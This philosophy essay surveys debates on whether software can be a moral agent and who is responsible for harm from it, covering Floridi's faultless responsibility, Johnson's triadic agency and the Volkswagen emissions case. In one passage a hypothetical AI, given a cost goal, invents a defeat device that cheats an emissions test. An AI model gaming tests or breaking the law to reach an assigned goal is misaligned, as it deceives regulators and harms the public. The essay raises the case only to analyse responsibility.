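A moral agent might need mental states because it needs consciousness. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), Kenneth Himma starts from two capacities that philosophers generally require of a moral agent. The first is the capacity to choose freely, which a person loses if someone injects them with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a rule relevant, and applying the rule correctly in clear cases.

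Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that both capacities presuppose consciousness, though neither explicitly includes it. He argues that praise and censure make sense only for a being that can feel something like pride or shame.

Behdadi and Munthe reply that one can understand rationality and most forms of moral competence as dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond suitably to a situation. A machine could have these without having any experiences. Himma's example of applying a rule is recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. A language model can say this and explain which facts make the rule relevant. Someone who still denies that it understands the rule has to say what is missing. The obvious candidate is consciousness, but the argument was meant to establish that consciousness is necessary.

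Himma's point about pride and shame is stronger, but Floridi can accept most of it. Himma equates being a moral agent with being open to praise and blame, while Floridi separates the two and agrees that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app.

### Whether to keep the word "agent"

Such misunderstandings led Johnson and Merel Noorman to examine the word "agency" in a chapter for Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), which also contains Floridi's revised paper. They found three conceptions of agency in the debate. The first is causal efficacy, or making a difference to what happens. The second is acting on someone's behalf, as a traffic light does for a police officer. The third is autonomy, in the sense of deciding and acting for reasons. They think morality applies only to beings with this kind of autonomy.

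Johnson and Noorman warn against shifting from one conception to another. Johnson's refrigerator keeps its temperature steady without her help, so an engineer might call it autonomous. But it works only while she pays her bill and the power company's employees come to work, and it does not act for reasons. Calling tax software an accountant is a useful metaphor, but it can hide important differences between the two. Fabio Tollon accepts the first two conceptions but has reservations about the third. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) observe that both scholars and storytellers seem to see the turning point as AI's move from merely causing things to happen to acting intentionally.

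Floridi's artificial agents fit none of the three conceptions exactly. They need more than causal efficacy, since he excludes earthquakes, but they need not act for anyone or have reasons. In papers from 2023 and 2025 he described AI as agency without intelligence. He therefore agrees with Johnson, against Powers, that there is no need to find a mind in the machine, but he disagrees with her that an agent must have one.

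Brey thinks the choice between such concepts should depend on what they help people notice. Calling artefacts moral agents rightly shows that they are not neutral, but it hides the difference between things that can deliberate and things that cannot. People can reason with a reckless driver but not with a speed bump, which they can only install, alter or remove. Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or influences moral behaviour. A speed bump is an intentional moral factor because somebody put it there to slow drivers down, while a pothole that has the same effect is an accidental one.

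This vocabulary suits the lost job offer well. The filter, the user's corrections and the employer's deadline are all moral factors, and an investigator can ask which of them to change. It suits language models less well, because people can give them arguments and sometimes get a different answer. Brey allows that some machines might deliberate about right and wrong, and suggests calling them quasi-moral agents if they cannot be morally responsible. Floridi would call them moral agents, so here he and Brey disagree mainly about whether the term "moral agent" should imply responsibility.

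Behdadi and Munthe would ask how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. They suspect that many participants in the debate have different concepts in mind and disagree less than they think. Their approach faces what they call the demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some human beings who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include those people may let in machines that don't belong.

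A hospital deciding whether a program may adjust a patient's treatment needs to know how often the program makes mistakes and who can overrule it. It can find out both without settling whether the program has beliefs. Other practices do depend on mental states. For example, a patient who receives an apology from the program has reason to ask whether the program feels sorry.

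## Who answers for the harm: accountability and responsibility

Floridi's critics object that a program cannot be a moral agent if nobody can sensibly blame it. He takes this objection more seriously than those about goals, intentions and freedom. He agrees that nobody can sensibly blame a program, but denies that this rules it out as a moral agent.

Floridi separates two reasons for withholding blame. Blame can be unfair, for instance because someone lacked information or had no alternative, or it can be misplaced altogether, as with a river. The critics have the second reason in mind. They think a moral agent is something that could in principle stand trial, which a program could not do.

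Floridi grants that the critics distinguish finding the source of a harm from judging whether the source deserves blame. They see no point in identifying a moral agent that nobody can hold responsible. He objects to their assumption that moral judgement is useful only for assigning responsibility. People also judge actions in order to teach, correct and prevent, and for that they need to know where the harm came from.

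Floridi distinguishes accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source, but it is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states.

This is an odd use of "accountable". An accountable official normally has to explain her decisions to people who can question her and impose consequences, but the email filter doesn't explain anything to anyone. "Source" would have been clearer, because a reader who hears that software is accountable could easily conclude that the software, rather than the company, will answer for the harm.

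### Children, dogs and Oedipus

Parents tell a three-year-old that hitting is wrong long before they hold the child responsible for hitting. Floridi treats this as an example of moral assessment without responsibility, and he is right. But parents talk this way partly because they expect the child to understand one day, which no one expects of an email filter.

Floridi anticipates this reply and gives the example of search-and-rescue dogs, which will never become responsible adults. The dogs save lives, although for them the search is a game. He thinks people are right to identify them as moral agents that can cause good or evil. A critic could accept his description of the dogs and still call them only a cause of good. The example also fits Johnson's view, since handlers train the dogs and decide where to send them.

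Oedipus tried to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but did both. Floridi says that Oedipus was accountable, as the only source of the evil, but not responsible, and that this tension defines the tragic. But Oedipus was an adult who acted for reasons. He meant to kill the man he met on the road, though he did not know that the man was his father. He therefore counts as an agent on Johnson's standard account.

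The examples of the child, the dog and Oedipus support the claim that something can be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. But all three have minds, so they do not show that something without a mind can be a moral agent. Floridi still needs the hospital case to support that claim.

### Censure without blame

Floridi wants people to censure harmful software without blaming it. Censure of people ranges from mild disapproval through isolation to capital punishment. The equivalents for a program are monitoring and modification, removal to a disconnected part of the network, and deletion without a backup. Antivirus software already offers users similar choices when it finds an infected file. Floridi suggests that society may eventually need agencies to police artificial agents, much as it needed police and courts for people.

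Floridi also considers whether programs could follow a professional code. The Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code has sixteen guidelines for ethical behaviour. He thinks they all make sense for software except the duty to improve public understanding of computing, and he doubts that one can reasonably expect this of every human engineer either.

Floridi compares repairing a harmful program to raising a river's banks against floods, which nobody regards as punishing the river. The comparison weakens his case, because people raise the banks without calling the river a moral agent. An engineer can likewise disconnect a filter just because it is faulty. Calling a program a moral agent has more effect on whether people then search for a responsible individual. Floridi counts it as an advantage that they can stop searching once they accept that the source of an evil may not be human.

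Floridi expects the search for an accountable human to fail for practical reasons. Teams write software, and their managers' decisions may matter as much as the programming. The result also depends on the people who wrote the specification and tested the code, on purchased components of uncertain origin, and on years of maintenance by others. Some programs are themselves written by programs, and programs running on the same system can interact in unforeseen ways. Floridi calls these difficulties insurmountable for the view that we can always find a human accountable.

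Most of the items on this list are decisions that people made. Many people may share responsibility for them, and tracing it will take a lot of work, but it does not follow that nobody is responsible. The unforeseen interactions support Floridi's view better, though even there he does not excuse the makers, since he thinks those who create artificial agents have a special responsibility for what they bring into the world.

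### Risk and delegation

In 2004 Andreas Matthias named the underlying worry the responsibility gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he argued that as computers become more complex and people become less able to control them directly, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for them.

Johnson says that releasing an unpredictable system is itself a risk. But she also says that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. By that principle, nobody seems to be responsible when a program learns to do something unexpected.

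Johnson can answer this difficulty by pointing to the decision to release the program. Even if the makers could not have foreseen the particular harm, they knew that they could not predict what the program would do, and they can be to blame for releasing it anyway. This answer works well for her worm-planting program, whose user meant harm from the start, but less well for an email filter whose makers tested it carefully and told customers to check the bin. If the filter discards a job offer, that may be bad luck within a reasonable risk, and Johnson does not say how much risk is too much.

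Johnson and Noorman argue that delegating a task to an artefact does not delegate responsibility for it. When a traffic light takes over a police officer's task, the city is still responsible for keeping the crossing safe. An officer, unlike a traffic light, can accept or refuse the duty and can be at fault for neglecting it.

Johnson and Powers had earlier described computers as surrogate agents, which act on someone else's behalf. A tax adviser is a human surrogate who pursues her client's interest in paying no more tax than he owes, within the rules of her profession. A tax program does much the same job, so people can ask of both whether they serve the client well and follow the rules. But the adviser has interests of her own, and might recommend a poor investment because she earns a commission on it. A program has no such interests, so if it steers customers towards an expensive loan,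 it is probably because someone at the company wanted to sell loans.

The comparison directs an investigator to the question of whose interests the program serves, which Floridi's description of an artificial agent leaves out.

### Harm that nobody intended

Johnson's approach works best when somebody made a bad decision. Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, looked at cases where there may be no such decision. He uses the term "distributed morality" for cases where people, programs or groups of both together cause something good or evil through interactions that are individually morally neutral or negligible.

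Floridi compares this to distributed knowledge. One person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it. Another knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but the two pieces of information together imply it.

Floridi's examples of distributed morality are mostly benign. The Co-operative Bank in Britain issued credit cards linked to charities and gave each charity 25p for every £100 spent on its card, plus a payment for each new account. One purchase makes almost no difference, but the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. Harm can also build up through many small actions. Because some of the agents may have no minds, Floridi judges such actions by their effect on whoever receives them and ignores motives.

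That leaves the question of who is responsible. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, points out that intentions do not add up as causes do. If Alice means to do one thing, Bob means to do another, and the two together cause a disaster, it does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause a disaster. Anyone who looks only for bad intentions will find nobody responsible. He proposes this procedure instead:

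1. Identify the good or evil action that the group has produced.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network, by default, as fully and equally responsible.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat the process until the outcome is satisfactory.

The third step resembles strict liability, the legal rule that someone can be liable for damage without having been careless or meant any harm. Floridi illustrates it with two Dutch cases. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, and in 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held three cyclists riding abreast all fully responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. In 1931, when four boats were moored abreast where the law allowed three, the same court had held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have been much harder to move.

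Floridi admits that the default rule can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, and he calls some of these cases tragic. His main defence is that everyone should know the rule in advance. If all the cyclists know that all of them will pay, the first two have a reason to stop a third from joining. He also accepts that the rule may make people too cautious, and suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks.

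Floridi borrows the third step from back propagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks, but the analogy does not support equal shares of responsibility. In back propagation, the training program calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly, which is closer to the ruling on the boats than to the one on the cyclists.

The proposal also fits poorly with Floridi's earlier use of the word "responsibility". In 2014 he reserved it for agents with the right intentional states. Two years later he assigned responsibility, regardless of intentions, to any agent in the network that meets his three criteria, and he said that some artificial agents meet them. Read literally, this makes some software responsible. But he says the aim is to prevent evil, not to punish anyone, so calling a program responsible may mean little more than that it needs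 repair.

### The Volkswagen case

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a defeat device, software that detected an emissions test and turned on the pollution controls only while the test lasted. In ordinary driving, emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

Johnson and Verdicchio use the Volkswagen case to explain what they call triadic agency. A user delegates a goal to a designer, the designer makes an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact supplies causal power that the people lack. They count Volkswagen's top management as the user, the engineers as the designers and the defeat device as the artefact. All three belong to the agency that produced the fraud, but only the people can be responsible for it, because only they have intentions.

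An investigator using this scheme would next ask what each group intended. Managers blamed the engineers, who allegedly could not meet the standard without more investment and did not want to tell their superiors. But the managers had set the goals for performance and for passing the test, and had created a culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure. Johnson and Verdicchio think these choices make the managers' intentions relevant even if the managers never ordered the fraud.

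Floridi's faultless responsibility fits only part of the case. He designed it for evils that arise from neutral actions, so it doesn't cover engineers who deliberately write software to cheat a test, who are to blame in the ordinary way. It fits the pollution better, because many drivers made ordinary trips that each added a negligible amount of exhaust but together did real damage.

The first step is to identify the excess pollution as the harm. The network that caused it includes the managers, the engineers, the people who sold the cars and the drivers. The defeat device is excluded because it does not learn. At the third step, everyone who remains is fully responsible, including the drivers. The company then repairs or withdraws the cars, regulators change the test, and both check whether emissions have fallen. If they have not, the process starts again.

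Nobody would want to leave the drivers fully responsible. Floridi can excuse them, because he lets responsibility vary with an agent's ability to avoid the outcome, and the drivers did not know what the software was doing. But ordinary blame also depends on whether someone could have avoided the harm, so these adjustments make his verdict on Volkswagen much less unusual than the default suggests.

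The default still matters for the managers. Under Floridi's scheme, they are responsible from the start unless they can show why they should not be, whereas the triadic scheme requires someone to establish what they intended or neglected.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and asks it to make the car pass the test without making it more expensive. The AI invents the defeat device by itself. They say it has taken the designer's place in the triad but has no intentions, so it cannot be malicious or negligent. They trace responsibility to the managers, and then to an earlier triad in which managers asked human engineers to build the AI. An investigator would ask whether the managers wanted solutions regardless of the law, and whether the engineers ignored an instruction to keep the AI within the law or failed to ask about legal limits.

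| Participant | Faultless responsibility | Triadic agency |
|---|---|---|
| Top management | Responsible by default for the pollution | User; responsible according to what it intended or neglected |
| Engineers | To blame for the fraud in the ordinary way, and responsible by default for the pollution | Designers; responsible according to what they intended or neglected |
| Defeat device | Not responsible, because it does not learn | Artefact; part of the agency but not responsible |
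| Drivers | Responsible by default, then released | Outside the triad |
| Learning AI in the engineers' place | Responsible by default, and open to correction | Designer; part of the agency but not responsible |

Johnson and Verdicchio also consider a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, that sets its own goals and fills all three places in the triad. They would still trace the chain back to the last people who delegated something to a machine, and ask whether those people had set adequate limits. They concede that the distance could make this difficult.

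They restrict responsibility to people because they see it as a way of motivating people to behave well. This is a good reason not to blame today's software in place of its makers. It does not support their claim that responsibility will always lie with humans, because a future machine might also behave better if it expected to be held responsible. They reply that intentions are not computational, but admit that they have no decisive evidence for this.

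### An objection to both schemes

By 2019, Johnson was willing to say that an artefact has causal agency and forms part of a larger agency. Some critics think this concedes too much. Fritz and Brandt (2019) argue that calling technology an agent or a moral agent is unconvincing descriptively and ethically, and that it leaves it unclear who is responsible when many parties are involved. They would reserve both terms for humans.

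In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz and Brandt, with Henner Gimpel and Sarah Bayer of the University of Augsburg, object that Floridi and Johnson, despite their differences, both tend to include the computer's behaviour in their concept of agency. The critics want separate terms for people and machines, and for the different ways each brings something about.

The objection applies better to Floridi than to Johnson. Floridi deliberately describes people and programs in the same terms, whereas Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish the causal agency of artefacts from the intentional agency of people. Their triad puts both kinds of agency under one heading, so a careless reader could miss the difference, but it does not obscure who had the intentions.

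One of the examples that Fritz and colleagues give is a harder test for everyone. Amazon built a machine-learning system to rate job applicants, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon eventually shut it down. For harm from systems of this kind, they list eight candidates for responsibility:

- the AI system
- the users, who may have to rely on a system they do not understand
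- the managers who chose it
- the organisation
- the data scientists
- the people who supplied the training data, often without knowing it
- the software engineers
- the developers of the underlying algorithm

The triad includes the managers and the engineers, but has no obvious place for people whose past decisions became training data. Floridi's default covers them and everyone else who contributed, and leaves distinguishing among them for later. Reserving the word "agent" for human beings removes the AI system, and perhaps the organisation, from the list, but an investigator would still have to choose among the other six.

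Floridi and Johnson agree more about responsibility than about agency. Both distinguish between the two and value responsibility because it influences what people do next. Neither wants to punish software, although under Floridi's 2016 wording some software would be responsible. Neither accepts complexity as an excuse. Floridi complains that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility", and Johnson and Verdicchio reject the idea that a system can be too complicated for any human to be responsible.

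Johnson and Floridi still differ over harm that follows from reasonable conduct. Suppose the email filter's makers tested it well, its user trained it sensibly and the employer set a normal deadline. Floridi would first hold all of them responsible for the lost job offer, then reduce the share of anyone who could not have prevented it. Johnson would look for someone who took an unreasonable risk. If she found nobody, she would blame no one, though the user might still have a claim against the company under strict liability.
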